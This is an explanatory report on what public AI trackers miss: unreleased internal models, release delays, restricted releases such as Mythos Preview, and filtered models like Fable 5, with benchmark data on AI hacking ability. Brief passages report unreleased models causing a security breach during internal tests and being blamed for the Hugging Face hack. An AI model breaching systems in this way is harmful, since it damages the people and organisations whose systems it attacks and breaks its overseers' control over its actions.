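# What public AI trackers miss: internal, unreleased, non-Western and specialized systems

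## What do public AI trackers record, and how does a system get into one?

An AI tracker is a public database, index, chart or leaderboard that records AI systems, or their measured abilities, over time. Forecasters, journalists and governments use trackers to judge how fast AI is improving, often by extending a trend line on a chart. To be included, a system must be one that people outside its developer can find, read about and, usually, test. How much a missing system distorts the trend depends mostly on why it is missing.

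### The main kinds of tracker

Model databases cover the most systems. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, keeps one that listed 3,731 machine learning models in late November 2026. Each record gives the model's name, developer, country and publication date, plus whatever Epoch can learn about the training hardware, the number of parameters, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Charts of the growth in training compute are based on these records, but the records don't directly measure a model's abilities.

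People measure AI abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark usually saturates, meaning it no longer separates the best models, after one to three years, so tracking a longer trend requires joining several benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by giving each model a single score. In mid-2026, Epoch AI was fitting the index to 41 benchmarks.

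The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. In the current version, as Epoch AI describes it, a statistical fit gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, such that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

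A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has the shallower slope, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one determine how much harder the new one is, which puts the two on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The fit doesn't use compute, release date or developer.

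METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

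The time horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run on its own. It is also not a sharp cutoff. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

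The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the time horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks that take a human two minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

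Preference leaderboards rank models by people's votes instead of scoring them against an answer key. On Arena, a website launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings, which translate into the odds of one model beating another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the ratings translate into little else, since going from a 50% to a 73% to an 88% chance of winning is not a gain of two equal units of ability.

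Stanford University's AI Index is the most familiar of the annual reports. It compiles figures on research, investment, policy and performance, many of them from other trackers, and its counts of notable models by country have come from Epoch's database. Such borrowing is common; Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page, for example, takes its figures directly from METR. As a result, a model missing from one tracker can easily be missing from others, and a reader who sees the same trend in several places may be looking at one set of observations. Separate measurements can also share a fault. The essay on y-axes suggests that an acceleration in 2024, visible in both ECI and time horizons, may come from a measurement artifact common to the two.

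### How one model became a data point

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. It is a useful example because it got into public trackers about as easily as any model does.

The announcement came first, and it gave outsiders a name, a date and something to cite. Inclusion in a model database depends more on documentation than on release. Epoch AI has an access label, "unreleased", for models the public cannot use, so a model that appears only in a research paper can still enter. If a company uses a model for its own coding or research and never describes it, the model is left out before any tracker's staff have made a decision about it.

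A system also has to be noticed before it can be added to a tracker. Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones may take months. This kind of search favors models mentioned in the news and on the big laboratories' own pages, which is presumably one reason why coverage of Chinese models is weaker.

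Epoch then applies its rules. To enter the database at all, a model must have reliable documentation of its existence and relevance, must include a component that learns, and must actually have gone through training, so a purely theoretical design does not count. To earn the label "notable", which many published counts use, it must also meet at least one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
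- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognized benchmark
- historical significance of an equivalent level
- equal or greater notability in the judgment of Epoch's staff

In late November 2026, 1,128 of the 3,731 models had the label. A flagship model from a large developer gets it without difficulty. But most of the criteria presuppose publicity. Citations need a paper and usually some years, a million users need a product, and a record on a benchmark needs a score that outsiders can see. Cost is the one criterion that a secret model could meet simply by existing, and it is no help if nobody outside knows about the model. (Only 225 records include an estimate of training cost.)

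The definitions also change. Another of Epoch's pages still lists the citation threshold as 1,000. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute at its release, while the guide to the database's fields uses the top five. Counts from different years are comparable only if the definition stayed the same.

Once a model has a row in the table, it still needs a training compute figure to appear on a compute chart. When a developer does not publish one, as Anthropic does not for its Claude models, Epoch AI tries to estimate it from the hardware, the length of the run and typical utilization, filling gaps with assumptions (for instance, that Google used the generation of its own chips current in that year). It grades the results: "confident" figures should be right within a factor of three, "likely" ones within a factor of ten and "speculative"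 ones within a factor of 30. Even with these estimates, only 1,429 models, or 38%, have a compute figure. In the discussion around ECI's launch, Epoch AI noted that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and many of the most capable models are closed and recent.

ECI only includes models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. If outsiders cannot run a model, it will have four usable scores only if the developer reports them. A model that scores above 90% on nearly every benchmark would also be excluded.

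To measure a model, METR needs working access to it and at least one to two weeks. Staff choose the software that lets the model use tools, launch about 1,000 runs, and check by hand for cheating. METR posted its estimate for Opus 4.6 on February 20, 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks, and few of them were very long. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR on November 20, gives new results from a suite that has much longer tasks, according to Faisal. The new results again cover public models.

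The last step is publication, which happens once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. METR sometimes begins work on a model before release, so a measurement can exist for some time before METR publishes it. METR also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the capacity to test everything. The page's May 2026 version names three recent models without a time horizon: Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to the model in this example. All three were public, but METR had not finished measuring them.

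A tracker can also drop a model later. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its earlier list. METR (2026) says it left out the others because some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the testing software, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out.

Giving an outside evaluator access to a company's internal evidence may not produce a data point on a public tracker. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine non-public evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

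### Why the reason for a gap matters

Deleting a random third of Epoch's entries would make the charts noisier, but it would not tilt a line through the average model, since strong and weak models would be equally likely to be removed. A line through the record holders would suffer a little more, because some of them would be missing and records would seem to fall later than they did. If releases came at a steady pace, though, that delay would stay about the same from year to year.

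If models are missing from the data because they are the best ones, collecting more data on the remaining models does not correct the trend line. The line becomes more precise but stays wrong, because every added data point comes from the same censored pool.

Public AI trackers mostly record the public frontier, which is the most capable systems that outsiders can use or test at a given date. Many readers mistake this for the internal frontier, which is the most capable systems that developers have at that date, released or not.

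The mistake can take two forms. Suppose the best model in existence scores 110, 120 and 130 in three successive years. If the best model that outsiders can test is always five points behind, a tracker will show 105, 115 and 125. This is level bias, where the line is too low but climbs at the right speed. If the gap instead grows from five points to seven and then nine, the tracker will show 105, 113 and 121, and progress of ten points a year will look like eight. This is slope bias, and it is worse for forecasting because the error grows with every year of the forecast, while a line with only level bias stays off by a fixed amount of time.

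Besides secrecy, a model's age and probably its domain affect whether it is recorded. In its coverage notes of June 2026, when the database held 3,545 models, Epoch AI described coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 (1,801 and 536 models), though the newest were added with a lag. It thought coverage was likely worse for more specialized domains, such as audio generation. It rated coverage for 2010 to 2018 as fair but less thorough, with 131 language and 152 vision models. It called coverage before 2010 "quite sparse", with 215 models against 3,306 after, and those early entries rely on textbooks and reviews.

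Each of these gaps biases a simple chart in a predictable direction. The lag makes the number of releases appear to fall in the latest months. The textbook entries are models that somebody still thought worth remembering decades later, while the recent records include many forgettable ones. A trend line through the average of all entries would therefore probably understate growth.

Errors in the human completion times can have the same two effects. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times. If they are systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon shifts up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Because horizons double about every four months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to roughly five months of progress, a level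 bias most forecasters could tolerate. But ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's figures suggest, the newest models' horizons are underestimated by more than the older ones', and the doubling time is wrong.

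## How far ahead of released models are the ones used inside AI companies?

For models that companies eventually release, the public evidence suggests an internal lead of a few weeks to several months. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published figures for "Model 2", a model it was keeping to itself. Its lead was small in general ability but larger on the company's own research problems. By November 2026, people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI were describing a much bigger gap, but they gave no numbers.

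People disagree about how wide the gap is. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argued that, increasingly, systems "considerably ahead" of anything the public can use stay inside corporate laboratories. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than their public ones. Skeptics reply that competition pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them, and that periods of internal-only use had been holding steady or getting shorter.

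Some of this disagreement may be about timing. The release delay is how long ago the internal frontier stood where the public frontier stands now, and it changes from week to week. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and releases each one a month later. For one month in every three, its staff have a model that outsiders lack, and for the other two months everyone has the same model. Someone who checks just after a release will find no gap, while someone who checks just before will find a whole generation. (Real companies also have half-trained models, so the gap probably never closes completely.)

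### Known release delays

The length of a delay also depends on the date it is counted from. Companies rarely say when they finished training a model or when their staff began using it, but they more often say when outside testers got a copy. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled these testing dates with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. A testing date shows only that some version of the model existed by then, so the company had usually had it for longer. Counting from that date can also overstate the delay, as with GPT-4o, whose testers started with snapshots that OpenAI was still training.

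A few models have an earlier starting point. OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to 12 months earlier, but he didn't make clear which of its two versions he meant. On March 26, 2026, Fortune (2026) found a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic said that training of Claude Mythos Preview was complete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the technical document that accompanies a release, is dated April 7. Model 2 comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

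| Model | What starts the clock | Start | Release | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of initial training; search for outside testers began the same month | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | miclchen |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training | January to April 2024 | June 2024 (first version) or October 2024 (second) | 2 to 5 months, or 6 to 9 | Amodei |
| GPT-4o | Outside testers' access | Early March 2024 | May 13, 2024 | About 2.5 months | miclchen |
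| o1-preview | Outside testers' access | September 3, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 9 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | Outside testers' access | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 4 weeks | miclchen |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | First announced result | July 2025 | Still internal on August 28, 2025 | More than a month | Delaney and Acharya |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outside testers' access | September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 7 days | miclchen |
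| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Outside testers' access | November 4, 2025 | Later that month | At least 10 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside testers' access | November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testers' access | January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 12 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | End of training | By March 26, 2026 | April 7, 2026, to selected organizations | At least 12 days | Fortune |
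| GPT-5.5 | Outside testers' access | April 2, 2026 | Later that month | At least 7 days | miclchen |
| Model 2 | Internal use | By July 15, 2026 | None planned | No end date | Anthropic |
| "Research" version of Claude | First announced result | November 2026 | Still internal on November 24, 2026 | Unknown | Mills |

Delays appear to have fallen from seven months to a week or two, and this is roughly true of the time between the start of outside testing and launch. Testers of GPT-4o started about ten weeks before launch, and since then the interval has mostly been one to four weeks. But the interval could have shortened because companies release models sooner or because they give testers a copy later, and these dates don't show which.

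Companies appear to have cut pre-release testing short. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Among the recent models that miclchen lists, only GPT-5 came close, as METR first got access four weeks before launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got its first copy of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. A company's own engineers can use a model for months before outside testers get a week's notice of it.

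The rows that count from the end of training are better evidence, but there are only three. GPT-4 took seven months to be released, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took between two and nine. Mythos Preview took at least 12 days to reach selected organizations, and Anthropic did not offer a model of its class for general use until June, more than two months after Mythos Preview's training ended. These delays could fit a flat or slightly shrinking trend, and they give little support to the idea that delays had lengthened by the spring of 2026.

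Average delays also leave out models that are never released, such as Model 2. If a company releases nine models after two weeks each and never releases a tenth model, the average delay is still two weeks.

### Model 2

In the Risk Report, which covers events up to July 15, 2026, Anthropic disclosed two new internal models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and the company did not expect to deploy it widely even internally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling Model 2 a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many tasks relevant to internal use". Anthropic added that this improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

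In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) took this last comparison to suggest that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes, because the earlier jump had been so large. The comparison doesn't show that, because a step smaller than a very large one could still be tiny.

Anthropic's measurements are more informative. It tested Model 2 on CoBench, an internal set of problems that had come up in the company's own research and engineering. The model has to find the root cause of each problem. 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the number of problems as 449 and the scores as follows:

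- Model 2: 62.8%
- Mythos Preview: 54.8%
- Mythos 5: 50.3%

Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85%. Model 2's score is therefore a little over a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to 85%.

The lead of 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 is about 56 problems. If each problem is treated as an independent trial, chance alone would typically produce a difference of around three points, so the lead is very probably real. Mythos Preview's 4.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is less certain, and it is odd because Mythos 5 is the newer model.

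According to thezvi, though, Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. This makes Model 2's lead look bigger. If the removed problems were half of the original set and all three models could solve them, a lead of 12.5 points on the remaining half would be a lead of about six points on the whole set.

The second measurement, of general ability, used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, with wide error bars. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, and at that rate 1.5 points is a little over a month of progress. By comparison, Mythos Preview scored roughly eight points higher than Opus 4.6.

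If Anthropic's units are similar to the public index's, a 1.5-point increase would raise a model's score from 50% to about 53% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, or to about 58% on one with ARC-AGI's, a difference a user might not notice.

Model 2 was about a month ahead on general ability and clearly further ahead on diagnosing research problems. thezvi guesses that the index understates the model because Anthropic did not try to give it a full range of general skills, which seems plausible for a model meant for internal use. If so, a tracker could score Model 2 correctly and still miss most of what makes it useful to Anthropic.

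Anthropic staff use both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for writing software, agentic work, and generating data to train other models. As a precaution, the company first deployed Model 2 only in parts of its operations with better controls.

Anthropic says Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and evaluates but does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. thezvi thinks the model might also be too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors. Weak demand could be another reason. 吕 cites figures from the payments company Ramp in which Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, accounted for only 11.4% of model-related spending. None of this contradicts Anthropic's explanation, and there is no direct evidence that danger was the reason.

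The figures all come from Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. 吕 argues that the disclosure signalled to investors that the company was still ahead. That is a fair reason for caution, although a company trying to exaggerate its lead would presumably have reported more than 1.5 points. A bigger problem is that Anthropic itself had trouble measuring the lead. Axios quotes it as admitting that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When every new model scores close to the maximum on a test, any gap between them looks small.

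The timing of Anthropic's 2026 releases suggests that a gap can open within weeks. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained. Taken literally, that means it had no better finished model when it released Mythos 5. By July 15 it had Model 2. It released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, but this did not advance its public frontier, because Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The next advance was Mythos 5.1 on September 1, which Anthropic called its latest and most capable model. Outsiders therefore waited at least 48 days for an equivalent of Model 2, and longer if Mythos 5.1 did not match it.

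### Results from unreleased models

The public sometimes learns of an unreleased model through something it has done. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems for school students. GPT-5, released a few weeks later, was a different model. At the end of August, Delaney and Acharya wrote that they expected the olympiad model to stay internal for months. During that period, GPT-5 was the wrong model to use as a measure of OpenAI's mathematical ability.

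Mills reports that in 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The mathematician had worked with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems that year.

A proof is unusually good evidence in that outsiders can check it without access to the model and without trusting the developer's tests, which nobody can do with a CoBench score. It also sets a minimum for the company's capabilities, because by the date of the announcement the company had a system that could produce the proof at least once, with whatever help the system received.

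It is much weaker evidence about how well the model usually performs. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem on any single attempt. Over 3,000 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

One success in 3,000 attempts can be enough in mathematics, because a proof checker can reject the 2,999 failures. Most office work has no such checker, so a model that is right once in a thousand attempts is useless there. METR's time horizon describes tasks on which an agent succeeds half the time, so a famous proof can't be converted into a time horizon, however long it would have taken a human.

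The finished proof alone also doesn't show how much credit the new model deserves, because the mathematician's guidance, the computing budget and the software around the model all contribute. To isolate the model's share, the company would have to give the same mathematician the same budget and a public model, and see how far they got. Companies also choose which results to announce, and they have little reason to publicize the problems on which their model made no progress.

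Mathematics also may not represent general ability. CoBench and Anthropic's index already rank Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview in opposite orders. A research version of Claude could be far ahead at proving theorems and barely ahead at, say, spreadsheet work. For all these reasons, a tracker can record very little from a single proof.

Security incidents can also reveal unreleased models. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. SiliconANGLE notes that an unreleased Anthropic model caused one of three breaches during the company's internal tests. These cases confirm that companies run capable agents that outsiders have never tested. They reveal little about how far ahead of released models these agents are, because released models caused the other two breaches.

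### Which view fits the evidence?

Delaney and Acharya argued more from incentives than from measurements. Once a model can do the work of a software engineer or researcher, they said, its developer may gain more by keeping it than by selling it to rivals who would use it for their own research. They expected that the gap would widen as models improved and that some important systems would never be released. They cited Gemini for Google, a coding assistant trained on Google's proprietary data and offered only to its own engineers.

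A year later, Model 2 fitted the second prediction well. It was internal-only, its largest measured lead was on AI research problems, and staff were using it to write code and training data. But the reason Anthropic gave for keeping it internal was more mundane than guarding an advantage, and a lead of about a month on general ability is hard to describe as "considerably ahead". Internal tools such as Gemini for Google are weaker evidence still. A model can be invaluable inside Google because it works better with Google's code, even if it is no more capable than a public model at anything else.

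The skeptics have the stronger case for the period up to mid-2026. Among the few models with a known training date, the delay before release has not grown, and Anthropic said that the flagship it released in June was the best model it had. Each big developer also has rivals close behind, so if it holds a model back for six months, it risks releasing something that a competitor has already surpassed.

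Their argument has a weakness, though, because it measures the lead in months, and a fixed delay means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. When Delaney and Acharya wrote, METR's time horizon was doubling about every seven months, so a two-month delay meant that the models insiders used had a horizon about 22% longer than the released ones. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the recent figure that Faisal relays, the same delay makes the horizon about 47% longer. The models used inside the companies could therefore feel further ahead, as people there say, even if skeptics are right that delays have not grown.

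Competition also keeps delays short only if companies are willing to release their models. That willingness was becoming less certain by August 2026, when Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. According to Mills, by November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely, and the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

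That article has more than two dozen sources, which is a lot, and people who use the models every day can compare them in a way that outsiders can't. But the sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" could describe one spectacular skill or a broad advance. Some of the sources also fear that executives will put profit before safety, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is public, though, and it also supports the article's claim.

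The article is consistent with the modest figures for Model 2, which describe mid-July. It appeared four months later, long enough for the horizon to double at the recent pace. The gap probably did widen in the second half of 2026, as releases slowed and internal work continued. Any estimate of how much it widened would be a guess, because neither company has published scores for the models that Mills's sources have in mind.

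Delaying a release for safety reasons widens the gap between internal and released models, but delaying training holds back the internal models too and gives outsiders time to catch up. The Anthropic spokesperson who answered Mills said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

Some of the people Mills describes would prefer to keep the most capable models inside the companies permanently and give outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. Those models would then have no release date, so outsiders would have to judge the gap from what the products can do.

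## What do trackers miss when a model is released only in part?

Many models are neither fully released nor secret. In a restricted release, the developer gives a model only to selected organizations. A developer can also sell a model to everyone but use filters to block public access to some of its abilities, which are called withheld capabilities. Developers release some models months after announcing them, or in a version that uses less computing time on each answer. They announce others but cancel them before release.

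Outsiders know that partly released models exist, so a database can list them, but their scores may be missing or may describe something other than the full model. The size of the error depends on the test. The filters that Anthropic put on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 probably had little effect on its scores on broad indices. But an outsider testing its hacking ability would mostly have measured an older model, which on one test succeeded a tenth as often.

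### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Through a program named Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to organizations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. Anthropic explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and that attackers could use the same ability. The company's safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

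Mythos Preview had benchmark scores from the first day because Anthropic published a system card for it, the company's first for a model without a general release. Ordinary researchers could not repeat the tests, though. The card also included a score on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and a day later Anthropic reworded that part to avoid confusion with the public index.

Only organizations with access could add independent scores. One was the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In later comments that Anthropic printed in its June system card, the institute said the model had completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it.

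METR added a time horizon for the model on May 8, a month after the announcement, so it evidently considered the restricted release public enough to include. METR issued its 16-hour warning the same day, which suggests that the model had reached the limit of METR's tasks. Arena could not have ranked the model unless Anthropic let the site's visitors use it.

METR's entry is for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", and its results may not apply to later versions. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some testers had an early internal version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Some people who doubted that Mythos Preview was a big advance were looking at results for the early version. If the model had been public, anyone could have settled the question by rerunning the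 tests.

### How far ahead was it at hacking?

For the same review, published on June 11, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single score, using a modified form of the ECI. Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, which means building a working attack from a known flaw. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

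If the trend had continued, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived in early November, and one as good as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23, in late July. A chart limited to public models would therefore have understated the frontier of hacking ability by roughly three and a half months of progress, although the wide intervals mean the error could be much smaller or larger.

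At least part of this gap was temporary. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview completed 69% of the available steps. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, scored 100%.

Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge, because no benchmark that still left room for higher scores measured how well models find flaws in source code. Instead it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This increase could reflect spending as well as a more capable model, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent that much on running it.

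The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier AIs were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left, so even a much better model would have found little. Epoch AI thinks that in practice Mythos Preview mainly improved on earlier models by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, since a model that can build an attack can check whether a suspected flaw is real.

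### Claude Fable 5 and the older model behind it

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model under two names, Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5 for the public. Both have the same trained parameters, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which filter requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, copying the model, or building frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, a request that sets off a filter goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal by default but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

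When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the filters on, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was nearly identical to Opus 4.8 at hacking and did not publish separate scores for Fable 5. The difference between the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 therefore estimates well how wrong an outside tester would be to treat Fable 5's results as the new model's ability. All the scores below are Anthropic's. The CyScenarioBench figures come from its launch post, as quoted by Epoch AI.

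| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete attack scenarios | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| ExploitBench | Average steps completed, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model found a flaw and got at least some power to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

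The error ranges from a factor of ten to almost nothing, partly because of how each test awards points. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely finished the attack, so counting only finished attacks makes the gap look very large. CyberGym may understate the gap, because Epoch AI suspects that the test is essentially saturated.

A tester who accepted the default refusals and counted each one as a failure would get a Firefox score close to zero. The same trained model could thus score about 88%, 9% or 0%, depending on who tested it and how. The 9% score is a fair measure of what the public can do with Fable 5, but on a chart of AI's hacking ability over time, it would make a large advance look like no progress since Opus 4.8.

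*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers coped:

- Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a composite of ten tests, let Opus 4.8 answer the filtered questions, about 8% of the total, and published the blended result. Fable 5 came first with 64.9.
- Vals AI published one score with Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 got 93.18% and second place by one method, and 55.56% and 94th place by the other.
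- The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those where Opus 4.8 stepped in. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the former, and the pass rate on the latter was 17.6%.
- ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

Blending distorts a broad index only slightly. If Fable 5's average lead over Opus 4.8 would have been the same on the filtered 8% of questions as on the rest, removing the filters would increase its overall lead by only about 9%. Vals AI's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. METR's time horizon could be distorted more, because its tasks include cybersecurity and machine learning. The tasks that Fable 5 did alone in Agents' Last Exam have a different weakness.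 The filters determined which tasks these were, so they may be easier or harder than the rest.

All these methods depend on testers knowing when a filter has acted. At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's use for AI research without telling users, and it dropped the secrecy after researchers complained (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By June 11, the system card described a visible switch to an Opus model instead. Someone who tested the model on AI research in its first days could have recorded a poor score with no sign that a restriction caused it.

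According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored them on July 1. Fable 5's release date remained June 9, but a tracker that had not tested it in the first three days had to wait almost three weeks.

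### Less computing time per answer

A model usually scores higher when it spends more computing time on each answer, so a developer can also withhold ability by selling only a low-compute setting. When it sells the high-compute setting too, outsiders can measure the difference. OpenAI's Pro versions use more computing per answer. In a mid-2026 table from Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 159.35, compared with 158.22 for GPT-5.5. That 1.1-point lead is small compared with the uncertainty intervals, which are over ten points wide.

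A tracker can also hide differences between settings. The same table lists GPT-5.2 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, but gives all five an ECI of 153.72 because Epoch calculates one score per model. Someone who runs GPT-5.2 without reasoning will probably get worse results than that score implies.

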